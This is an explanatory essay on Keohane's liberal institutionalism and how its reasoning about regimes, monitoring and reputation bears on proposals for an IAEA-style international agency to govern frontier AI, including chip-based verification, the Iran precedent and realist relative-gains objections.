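# Liberal institutionalism and proposals for international AI institutions

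## How can institutions make rival states cooperate when nobody can enforce their agreements?

Liberal institutionalism is the theory in international relations that self-interested states can cooperate without a world government because international institutions give them information about one another and make agreements easier to reach and keep. The American political scientist Robert Keohane gave the theory its standard form in *After Hegemony* (1984), which deals mainly with trade, money and oil. Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and United Nations officials have proposed international bodies to govern advanced artificial intelligence, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. Such a body would need rival governments to accept limits and keep to them, although nobody could compel them to. Whether it is reasonable to expect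 this depends largely on whether Keohane was right and how far his reasoning applies beyond the cases he studied.

### Anarchy and the prisoner's dilemma

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states that can enforce their agreements. The term does not imply disorder, since states under anarchy still trade, sign treaties and keep most of them. But a government whose partner cheats cannot turn to a court backed by police, and has to rely on its own means. Realists, who explain world politics by states' competition for power and security, conclude that institutions can have little effect of their own.

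Keohane thinks it unsafe to infer, whenever cooperation fails, that the parties' interests clashed. Anyone who always inferred this would have to say that the First World War served the interests of the Austrian, German and Russian empires, none of which survived it. Parties who would all gain from cooperating can fail to do so because of the situation they are in. The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. A prosecutor questions two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves thirty days. If both confess, each serves a year. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves five years. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve a year instead of thirty days. Two governments deciding whether to raise tariffs or build a weapon can face the same choice.

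### The theory Keohane was answering

In the 1970s the leading explanation of how states escape this trap was the theory of hegemonic stability. A hegemon is a country strong enough, and willing, to set and maintain the main rules between states. On this theory an open world economy needs a hegemon, because only a dominant state gains enough from order to maintain it and has the means to reward and punish the rest. The obvious example was the United States after 1945, which led other states in setting up the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The theory implied that the order would decay as the hegemon declined, and by the early 1980s the United States was plainly less dominant economically than it had been in the 1950s.

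In *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982), Keohane pointed out three facts that did not fit hegemonic stability theory. Institutions lagged well behind shifts in power. Some lasted longer than others in the same field, even though the same hegemon backed both. And international rules covered far more ground in the late twentieth century than in the late nineteenth, when Britain was supposedly hegemon. Borrowing from economics, Keohane argued that the theory dealt only with the supply of institutions and took states' demand for them for granted, so he set out to explain the demand.

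He had already done some of the groundwork with Joseph Nye in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). Keohane and Nye described a condition they called complex interdependence, in which societies deal with one another on many issues, through many channels besides their foreign ministries, and military force is of little use for settling disputes. They also argued that a country gains power when it needs a trading relationship less than its partner does, because it can threaten to walk away. But in their history of relations between the United States and Canada from 1920 to 1970, ties between groups on either side of the border often strengthened the weaker country's hand. Keohane again acknowledges the role of power in *After Hegemony*, where he concedes to the realists that the most powerful members will largely shape any institution, in pursuit of their own interests.

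### Cooperation is a response to conflict

Keohane distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which each state's policies happen to help the others even though it made them without considering anyone else. States in harmony have no need to negotiate. Cooperation occurs when governments adjust policies that would otherwise conflict, and discord results if they do not try. Trade among friendly countries shows why harmony is rare. All of them may gain from it overall, but imports hurt particular industries, which then demand protection at the expense of people abroad. On this definition, conflict between two states is not evidence that they are unlikely to cooperate, because without conflict they would have nothing to adjust.

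Keohane focuses on institutions called international regimes. He uses a definition that a group of scholars worked out at a conference and Stephen Krasner published in 1983. It describes a regime as the "principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge" in one area of policy. The four parts run from general to specific. In the nuclear non-proliferation regime, the principle is that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, and the norm is that members should not make it easier. Rules set out particular rights and obligations, and procedures are the ways to apply and change them. A regime is therefore wider than an organisation such as the IAEA, which is one part of the nuclear regime.

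### Coase's theorem turned around

The sixth chapter of Keohane's *After Hegemony* contains the core of the theory, and it starts from a result that seems to make institutions unnecessary. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people can bargain their way out of the harm they do one another, whichever side the law favours. Keohane's example is a paint factory whose soot dirties the washing in a laundry's yard. The laundry could move its drying indoors for $20,000, which is less than the soot costs it, and the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. The soot stops whether or not the law makes the polluter pay, because the law determines only who bears the cost. If the factory is liable, it cleans up at its own expense. If it is allowed to pollute, the laundry can offer it, say, $15,000 to clean up, which leaves both better off.

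Sovereign states are in roughly the same position as the second laundry, because a country harmed by a neighbour's policy generally has no legal remedy but can offer a deal. So one could read Coase as showing that states need no institutions, and that any remaining discord must reflect real conflicts of interest.

Keohane inverts the Coase theorem, using its conditions to explain why states often fail to make bargains that would benefit them all. The theorem requires perfect information, zero transaction costs, and a legal framework that settles who is liable for what. World politics offers none of these, so states have a reason to build regimes as partial substitutes. Keohane also draws on Coase's critics, who point out that when three or more parties can bargain without transaction costs, coalitions may form and dissolve endlessly because some member can always do better in a different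 one. A useful regime therefore lowers transaction costs for some deals and raises them for others.

Regimes can do least about the first missing condition, liability, because governments guard their autonomy and will rarely accept a body with authority over them. In his 1982 article, Keohane compared regimes to contracts and warned against seeing them as failed attempts at world government. In the book, he likens them to the tacit understandings among a few large firms, which no court would enforce but which still let each firm know what to expect from the others. Regimes also help to establish who has broken a rule, even when nobody can enforce it.

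Regimes can do more about transaction costs, the economists' term for the costs of making and running agreements. A regime settles general rules once, so governments need not reopen them for each dispute, and it usually provides a meeting place and a secretariat. Each further issue then takes less work to handle than the last. A regime also raises the transaction costs of deals that break its rules. GATT, for example, turned discriminatory tariff arrangements between two countries into violations, which justified retaliation and soured negotiations on other goods.

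Grouping issues under one regime also lets governments trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. Keohane argues that this is otherwise hard because, when a separate ministry handles each issue, any trade leaves one ministry worse off, and that ministry will resist. When a regime groups issues together, governments tend to do the same, so the trade can take place within a single department. The same mechanism can make trades between regimes harder, a drawback that advocates of specialised agencies seldom consider.

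### Information, and the used-car problem

Keohane considers providing information the most important function of institutions. He draws on George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not, so buyers offer less for every car, and owners of good ones keep them off the market. As a result, sales that would have benefited both sides never happen. A government considering a treaty is in the buyer's position. It needs to know what its partner will do in a few years, when circumstances may have changed, but the partner has every reason to sound sincere.

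Talking does not solve this problem, because dishonest governments can offer the same assurances as honest ones. Keohane cites Thomas Schelling's 1960 discussion of how the United States might convince the Soviet Union that it was not planning a surprise attack. Telling the truth would not have been enough, and the Americans would have had to open their forces to outside observation. For the same reason, Keohane doubts the common complaint that a leaky government bargains at a disadvantage. Foreigners can see how much support a policy has within an open government, but they will discount a secretive government's promises, even sincere ones.

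Two related problems are familiar from insurance and banking. An agreement may encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent, as when large banks lend recklessly because they expect a central bank to rescue them. And the parties keenest to join may have the least to contribute. Keohane observes that in schemes for sharing research, weak states have much to gain and little to give, and the schemes fail without strong states. Monitoring helps with the first problem. For the second, he proposes linkage, which ties an agreement to other issues so that a state that breaks its promise faces consequences on those issues too. Linkage restrains members who might default, but it does less to bring in a strong state that sees no advantage in joining.

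### Why governments keep agreements that nobody enforces

Keohane explains why a selfish government might obey a rule even when it would benefit from breaking it. He contrasts "myopic self-interest", the gain on a single issue taken in isolation, with the effects of a violation on everything else the government wants. Suppose a country's makers of nuts and bolts demand import quotas. Quotas might serve the government's interests if nuts and bolts were all that mattered, but they would break GATT rules and could hurt any effort by the same government to open foreign markets for its semiconductors.

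He concedes that direct retaliation is an unreliable sanction. Punishing a violator also hurts the punisher, so each victim would prefer another to do it, and by the time he wrote, GATT members had used the formal retaliation procedure only once, without effect. The fear of setting a bad precedent is an even weaker deterrent, because the rule-breaker bears only a small part of that damage. Concern for reputation is a stronger one, because the violator alone bears the loss. Other governments will refuse the next proposal from a government with a record of broken promises, or demand more in return for agreeing. Regimes can therefore manage without central enforcement, because they set the standard by which members judge each other's conduct and help to make that conduct visible, and each member then decides separately whom to trust.

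Keohane notes in a footnote, drawing on the legal scholar Philip Heymann, that reputation restrains a party only if its actions are not secret and the others can still retaliate. Even then, it secures only rough compliance. In the 1970s, for example, governments under pressure from their steel and textile industries turned to "voluntary" export restraints, which got around GATT without directly breaching its explicit prohibitions.

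### What monitoring is worth

All this assumes that the same parties will meet again. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated with no known end, a player who cheats today can lose more later than they gain now. The political scientist Robert Axelrod showed that a simple strategy called tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, does well against a wide range of opponents if the players care enough about the future.

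A small calculation shows how much depends on detection. The numbers are purely illustrative and do not come from Keohane. Two states have agreed on a limit, and in each round they receive these payoffs, the row state's first:

| | Other state complies | Other state cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Once either state detects cheating, cooperation ends for good and both receive 1 a round. Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. A state that always complies gets 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, or 3/(1 − *d*). If a state cheats and its partner finds out before the next round, the cheater gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Complying is at least as good as cheating when *d* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. Governments can therefore sustain the agreement if they value the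 next round at least half as much as this one.

Suppose that cheating goes undetected for three rounds. The cheat collects 5 three times before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes *d*³ ≥ 0.5, so *d* must be at least 0.79. If cheating goes undetected for ten rounds, *d* must be at least 0.93, even though the states' interests are the same. An inspectorate with no power to punish anyone could therefore make the agreement workable for far less patient governments by cutting the delay from ten rounds to one.

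Detection does not have to be certain, either. If each round of cheating has a chance *p* of being detected at once and otherwise stays hidden, the condition is *d* ≥ 1/(1 + *p*), so an inspector who catches one violation in four can sustain an agreement between states with a discount factor of at least 0.8. Inspection cannot so easily offset a very large payoff for cheating. If that payoff rises from 5 to 50, *d* has to reach about 0.96 even with immediate detection. These calculations also assume that each state cares only about its own payoff, which realists deny.

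In their 1985 article "Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy", Axelrod and Keohane argued that the prospect of future dealings best supports cooperation when the parties have long time horizons, the stakes stay regular from round to round, information about others' actions is reliable, and news of a change arrives quickly. Institutions can do a good deal to make information more reliable and timely, but they have much less influence over time horizons and the regularity of stakes.

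### Easier to keep than to build

The obstacles that make regimes useful also make them difficult to create, since the parties must negotiate a regime while unsure of one another. If regimes were easy to build, Keohane remarks, there would be little point in having them, because governments could strike a fresh deal whenever a problem came up. Starting one may take a hegemon, as with the IMF and GATT, or a sudden crisis, as with the International Energy Agency, which oil-consuming countries founded in the 1970s to share supplies in an emergency.

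A regime is easier to keep than to create. Once it exists, officials know their counterparts, information flows, and scrapping the regime would not recover the money and effort spent building it. Members may therefore keep the existing rules even if they would all have preferred somewhat different ones. Keohane borrows a model of collusion among firms from the economist Oliver Williamson, in which a group can settle at either a high or a low level of cooperation. Moving up from the low level takes much better conditions than staying at the high one. Keohane's answer to the hegemonic theory is that the conditions of 1945 may have been necessary for building the postwar regimes but not for keeping them.

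The argument is less encouraging for anyone who wants a new institution. Keohane maintains that states can create regimes without a hegemon if their shared interests are important enough and a fairly small number of governments can watch one another and make each other's welfare depend on continued compliance. He adds that earlier regimes help, since new ones usually grow out of the confidence they built. But while he explains why states might want a regime, he does not claim that they will build every one that would benefit them.

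### The limits Keohane set, and his later doubts

The rivals in *After Hegemony* are mostly commercial. Keohane expects substantial cooperation among "the advanced market-economy countries", and his examples include the seven-nation economic summits and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which then had twenty-four members. Many of these countries were also military allies who relied on American protection against the Soviet Union. They had large interests in common, dealt with one another constantly, and could observe most of what mattered, since a tariff is hard to hide from the exporter who pays it. Keohane did not test the argument on military adversaries. He also noted in passing that governments seeking status may refuse a deal that benefits everyone if it helps others more, a point his realist critics later made central.

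Showing that an institution is useful does not show that it arose for that reason, or that no alternative would have worked as well. Keohane insists that regimes are not good simply because they are cooperative. A regime that serves its members may harm everybody else, as a cartel does.

In a December 2016 lecture, *International Institutions In an Era of Populism, Nationalism, and Diffusion of Power*, Keohane (2016) returned to the question of American leadership in a form the book had not quite anticipated, asking whether the "American Century" would survive the populist turn in American politics. Keohane and Nye (2025), in *The End of the Long American Century*, were more alarmed. They granted that President Trump was acting from strength, and explained that strength with their 1977 argument. China exported about three times as much to the United States as it imported, so it had more to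 lose from tariffs, although it could retaliate by withholding rare minerals or punishing American companies such as Apple and Boeing. But they objected that Trump was using this strength to attack the interdependence it came from. He had withdrawn the country from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and in their view he had shaken all three supports of international order, namely a stable distribution of power, shared norms, and institutions.

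Keohane and Nye still believed that climate change and pandemics would force states to coordinate, and that leaders would have to build and maintain institutions to do it. In 1984, *After Hegemony* addressed the worry that the United States would become too weak to hold regimes together, and argued that the other members would find them worth keeping. By 2025 the United States was, in their judgement, still the most powerful country in the world, but it was leaving by choice. The 1984 argument still applies to the remaining members, though it is harder to apply to problems they cannot solve without the United States.

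## What would the proposed AI institutions do, and would an IAEA for AI work?

In *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for systems far more capable than human-level AI. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could follow before any international body existed. The founders wanted no licences or audits for models well below the threshold. They also suggested that developers might agree to cap the yearly growth in AI capability, with the new body backing the agreement. Such an agreement between competitors would work roughly like a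 cartel, so Keohane's warning about such regimes applies here.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the idea three weeks later. In *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (2023), he noted that AI's developers were comparing its dangers to nuclear war. He then told reporters that he would favour an agency "inspired by" the IAEA, according to China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) described the IAEA as knowledge-based, with some regulatory powers. Creating such an agency requires an agreement among governments, so Guterres could only endorse one.

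### Eight functions and four possible bodies

In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed account of what such bodies might do. Some of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The paper starts from the fact that AI built in one country can harm people in another, through misuse or accident, so domestic regulation cannot fully protect anyone. Governments competing for advantage also have a reason to regulate too little. The paper derives eight functions from these problems. Four concern science and technology: conducting safety research, building expert consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and providing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping governments apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips, data and models.

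Ho and colleagues grouped the functions into four possible bodies. One of these, a Commission on Frontier AI, would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate. They doubted that it would have enough science to assess, because research on the risks of advanced AI was thin compared with the 14,000 papers used in a recent IPCC assessment. Without an established scientific field, governments might also find it easier to bend the findings to their interests.

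An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps check compliance. Its precedents include the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Monitoring could range from self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centres. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to get harder as monitoring became more intrusive. Standards might also lag behind the technology, and some states might not join. To encourage them to join, members could refuse AI imports from uncertified countries, much as states close their airspace to flights from countries without ICAO certification.

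The Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced systems and share them with countries that lack them. Ho and colleagues compared it to Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries, and to the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel. Many of these countries lack the infrastructure and training to use such systems, and sharing them could spread dangerous capabilities. An AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing power on the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. But companies might refuse access to models that visiting researchers could copy, and the project might draw safety researchers away from those companies.

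In a wider survey of proposals, written in 2023 for what is now the Institute for Law and AI, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos distinguished seven models. They separated coordinating national regulation from enforcing restrictions, two tasks that Ho and colleagues gave to a single organisation. The distinction matters because governments willing to coordinate their regulations may still refuse to admit inspectors.

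Ho and colleagues also tabulated which functions would serve which goals. The goal closest to Keohane's problem of rival states was managing geopolitical risk. The right-hand column below, which is not from Ho and colleagues, adds the nearest mechanism in Keohane's theory.

| Function | Would it help manage geopolitical risk? | Nearest mechanism in Keohane |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | No | None directly; it produces knowledge that all can use |
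| Consensus on opportunities and risks | No | Information about the problem, though not about partners |
| Developing frontier AI | Maybe | Linkage, if members share the results |
| Access to frontier AI | Maybe | Linkage: access in return for compliance |
| Safety standards | No | A shared yardstick for conduct; cheaper bargaining |
| Help in applying standards | No | Lower costs of running an agreement |
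| Monitoring compliance | Yes | Information about partners, on which reputation depends |
| Controlling inputs | Yes | Easier monitoring, and a possible sanction |

Only monitoring and input control get a plain "yes". Keohane would probably have expected this, because a government, like the used-car buyer in his example, needs to know about the other party. An expert commission could persuade two governments that they face the same danger, but that wouldn't tell either of them whether the other was cheating. Yet Ho and colleagues were least hopeful about monitoring, which they thought would be "highly difficult" to do adequately across major geopolitical divides.

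None of the paper's 51 references is to Keohane, Krasner or other work on regime theory, even though one of its authors, Duncan Snidal, is a political scientist known for his work on how states design institutions. Its reasoning still resembles the theory's. It argues, for example, that states stay out of agreements because they fear secret violations, and that monitoring might reassure them. But it lacks Keohane's account of when governments manage to build a regime, and treats participation mainly as a problem of finding the right incentives.

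### How IAEA safeguards work

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept these checks, called safeguards, on all its nuclear material.

The process starts with a declaration. The government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and each facility keeps accounts for one or more "material balance areas". At intervals the operator measures everything on site and files an itemised list. The IAEA then checks whether the books balance:

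missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts an accounting period with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 40, ships 50 and counts 88 at the end. Two kilograms are missing. The cause may be theft, but it may equally be material stuck in pipes or an imprecise scale, so the IAEA asks whether measurement error could explain the gap. At a plant handling 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent error would be 80 kilograms. This is one reason the IAEA does not rely on accounts alone.

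IAEA inspectors visit sites, count and weigh items, take samples for laboratory analysis, and install seals and cameras. The agency judges its performance against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, and sets a target time for detecting the loss of that much.

| Material | Significant quantity | Target time for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three months if in spent fuel |
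| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month if unused |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The IAEA's targets for detection time are shortest for material closest to being usable in a bomb. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they correspond to limits on how long a player can cheat undetected.

If inspectors cannot resolve a discrepancy, the director general reports it to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can find the state non-compliant and refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. The IAEA itself can suspend assistance and membership privileges, but it cannot force a state to comply.

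Those five permanent members are also the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, which does not require them to accept comprehensive safeguards. The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. It has never policed the arsenals of the United States, the Soviet Union or its successors. An agency for frontier AI would have to inspect the leading powers themselves, so American-Soviet arms control is in this respect a closer precedent, though a mixed one. Belfield (2024) recalls in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up agreements, and that the treaties of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead.

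### What would play the part of uranium?

Inspectors need something to count, and chips are easier to track than an AI model's software, which is easy to copy and hide. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips running together for months. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, compares the chips to uranium and the training run to enrichment. Many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three suppliers, while the sensitive nuclear-related goods that exporting states control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Belfield estimates that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip, so a control regime could leave nearly all computing unaffected.

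Inspectors could also get information from the chips themselves. An inspector might send a coded challenge to a chip and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply shows that the chip is near its declared location. Other challenges could test whether a chip is busy with an undeclared job without revealing what the job is.

A rule would still need a threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training computation as a proxy, because the science of AI safety is too immature to identify dangerous systems directly. Several governments had already settled on about 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40 per cent of that in practice, so roughly 32,000 of them would cross the threshold in ninety days. Half as many would cross it in six months,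 so the "significant quantity" of chips depends on how long they run.

A more serious problem is that the computing needed to reach a given capability shrinks over time, while eight kilograms of plutonium will still be enough for a bomb in twenty years. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls about tenfold every two years. If that rate held, a $100 million model would cost $1 million four years later. Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that it catches only a few frontier systems. That keeps the burden on industry light, but a capability that was dangerous at the old threshold would then fall outside the rules just as it became cheap.

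Another difficulty is that anyone who obtains a copy of a trained model can run it without repeating the training. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limits. They point out that AI is mostly in private hands, that it changes faster than institutions do, and that no event has united governments about its risks as Hiroshima did about the bomb. Chips also emit no radiation to detect. Mauricio Baker, in one of the more hopeful studies, argued that verification could become about as manageable as in the nuclear case if governments concentrated on hardware and prepared early.

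Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful even where it fails. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and AI proposals that lock in one country's lead may be rejected for the same reason. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but a weaker one for modelling an AI institution on the IAEA.

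Belfield defends the blueprint against the objection that governments disagree about the risks by arguing that testing frontier models will produce evidence. He answers the objection that AI is intangible by pointing to the size of the data centres, and he denies that the IAEA has failed. But he concedes that his scheme would be much less attractive if progress stopped depending on ever larger amounts of computing power, or if developers learned to spread training across many small sites.

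### An agency backed by control of chips

Belfield's paper, written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025, proposes an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would set standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. The agreement would copy the NPT's rule against exporting nuclear material to states without safeguards. Members would sell advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. Because chips go out of date quickly, a country could not simply stockpile them and then leave.

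He proposes to build both gradually. Government institutes would test models, agree on common methods, and only later pilot inspections of data centres. Meanwhile, chip companies would give each advanced chip an identity number and record its transfers in a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start the registry. Random audits and security features on the chips would follow, and the last step would be refusing to supply non-members. He notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to reach its model inspection agreement.

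The arrangement gives states a reason to join, which an inspectorate alone may not. It applies Keohane's idea of linkage, with chips as the other issue. The incentive is strongest for countries that want chips but cannot make them, and weakest for a rival that can build its own supply. Belfield thought China was years or even decades from independence in chips, and he expected the agency to consist mainly of American allies, without China. Such a club could stop its members from undercutting one another's safety rules, but it would leave the main rivalry unchanged or worsen it, as Belfield partly acknowledges. He replies that American export controls already shut China out, and that his agreement would at least offer a way back in.

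In 2023, Robert Trager and others proposed a looser alternative that would certify countries' regulation instead of inspecting companies and data centres. It would require less of governments, but it would leave each government to vouch for its own companies, which would do little to reassure rival governments.

### Which IAEA tools could work for AI?

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined the IAEA's tools individually, whereas most of the debate over an IAEA for AI treats the agency as a single thing to copy or reject. She listed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and looked for an equivalent of each in model development and in computing hardware. She then judged them by technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, the willingness of those who would have to act, and the time required.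 She takes no position on whether the world should have an IAEA for AI.

The 24 tools fall under three streams of information: what states report, what inspectors collect, and what comes from other sources, such as news reports and satellite images. The IAEA compares the streams, so to go undetected, a false declaration has to match evidence that the state does not control. Krawec discusses three of the tools at length.

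She rates the IAEA's open-source database as highly feasible for AI. It automatically gathers news, scientific papers, social media posts and other public material twice a day, and analysts check the entries. Independent researchers could build an AI version without anyone's permission. She gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting, in which states tell the IAEA more than they must. AI companies already publish "system cards" describing their models' abilities and risks, and could add incident reports or audit results, but only if they chose to. She gives a low rating to the physical inventory list. An AI equivalent would list the chips and other hardware in a data centre, and somebody would need the power to demand it.

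The most feasible of these three options are the ones a suspicious rival would want least. Public sources and voluntary reports are available now, but a developer with a secret project would leave it out of both. The inventory could expose such an omission, but it requires the agency whose feasibility is in question. The ratings are one researcher's judgement rather than the result of trials, but they suggest a sensible order of work, and Krawec recommends starting with the database.

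An Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) post examined a broader sample, 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, and recommended three layers of inspection for an AI treaty. It set aside whether the United States and China would ever sign one, but that question is hard to separate from how inspections would work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that whether an agreement is politically possible can depend on whether states are able to verify it.

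### Iran, and the worth of detection without enforcement

Critics of the IAEA model usually cite Iran. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz that it had not declared to the IAEA. Inspectors then uncovered many years of unreported work. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in 2006. Iran continued to enrich uranium after the Council imposed sanctions.

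In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed them the following year. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation and the inspectors left. Later that year they returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones, and the IAEA could no longer verify where about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent was. That stock contained some 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities.

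Akash Wasil's Lawfare article *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024) used Iran among other cases to argue that such agencies are valuable but limited. The events of 2025 support both points. For years inspectors told other governments how much uranium Iran had and how highly enriched it was, so those governments could plan accordingly. In 1992 inspectors also found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium declaration, fourteen years before the country tested a bomb. But the agency's findings did not determine what other states would do in either case, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran broke down even though inspectors had reported compliance.

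The record supports Keohane's claim that information is useful without central enforcement, provided that somebody is willing and able to act on it. But Iranian officials complained that the Board's finding had given Israel a pretext to attack. A government that expects an adverse report to precede an air strike has less reason to let inspectors in, and the same would hold for a government asked to disclose the location of its largest data centres. Keohane's theory gives this problem little attention.

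Inspectors may have less time to catch a violation with AI than with nuclear weapons, because a state with enriched uranium still has to build a weapon, while a finished model is ready to copy. They would need to detect a forbidden training run while it was under way, which makes continuous monitoring of chips more useful than an annual visit.

### The calls of 2026

OpenAI returned to the idea repeatedly in 2026. In New Delhi in February, Altman proposed a body similar to the IAEA, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. By May the company was backing an American-led body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). On 8 June, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. They did not mention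 the IAEA or say who would decide when slowing was necessary.

Altman gave more detail in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his plan for a forum that would set standards, assess risks and offer the technology to countries that "participate and follow the rules". He named the IAEA as a model, alongside aviation and financial regulation. The plan is some way from the inspectorate proposed in 2023. Its main incentive for joining is access to AI, as in the Frontier AI Collaborative, and that would do little to attract a state with its own frontier models. SiliconANGLE identified enforcement as the open question, since outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre.

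In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) expected Guterres's successor as UN secretary-general to matter greatly for AI governance. On 16 September, one candidate for the post called for the world to regulate AI like nuclear weapons, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). She also warned that a third world war would involve AI, Lrytas reported in *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). Taken literally, her comparison would mean adopting the NPT's division between a few recognised nuclear powers and all other states.

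Speaking in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Governments could start exchanging incident reports without first agreeing on who may inspect whose data centres.

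## Do the realist objections defeat the case for AI institutions?

Inspectors can ease a government's fear that the other side will cheat on an agreement. But realists point out that even if inspectors caught every violation, a government might still refuse to join because it expected its rival to gain more from the agreement.

### When the rival gains more

Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, built his case against Keohane and other liberal institutionalists on this point. He called states "defensive positionalists", whose main aim in any relationship is to stop others from advancing relative to them, because a state's safety ultimately rests on its relative capability. A state will therefore turn down a deal, or leave one, if its partners gain more, even when its own gain is large. Grieco put the idea into a formula:

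U = V − k(W − V)

Here *V* is the state's own payoff, *W* is its rival's, and *k* measures how much the state cares about the gap between them. Grieco held that *k* is always above zero, even between allies. Suppose that a deal would give country A 3 and country B 4, while no deal would give each of them 1. (These numbers are illustrative, not Grieco's.) A values the deal at 3 − *k* and the alternative at 1, so it accepts only if *k* is below 2. B accepts whatever its *k*. If B can pass half a point to A, both end up with 3.5, so A also accepts whatever its *k*.

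A's choice also depends on what it expects without a deal. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, thought Grieco had neglected this, and points out that a state facing destruction will join an alliance that benefits its ally far more than itself. If A and B would each get −10 without a deal, A accepts the uneven deal for any *k* below 13. But if A expects to get 5 on its own, it refuses even if it does not mind the gap.

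With AI, these expectations may matter more than *k*. A government has good reason to accept terms that somewhat favour its rival if it thinks an unrestrained race could end in disaster for everyone, but little reason to accept any limit if it expects to win. Dividing the gains more evenly would not change the mind of a government that expects to win, but evidence about the dangers might. An expert body like the IPCC could therefore help even without carrying out inspections.

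### How many rivals a state has

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Snidal, who later worked on the paper by Ho and colleagues, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but argued that the effect weakens as the number of competitors grows. One reason is that a state with many neighbours can find allies against any one of them. Another reason appears if a country C is added to the example, takes no part in the deal and stays at 1. The deal leaves A one point behind B but two points ahead of C. If A minds both gaps equally, its relative position improves on average, so it accepts the deal however large *k* is.

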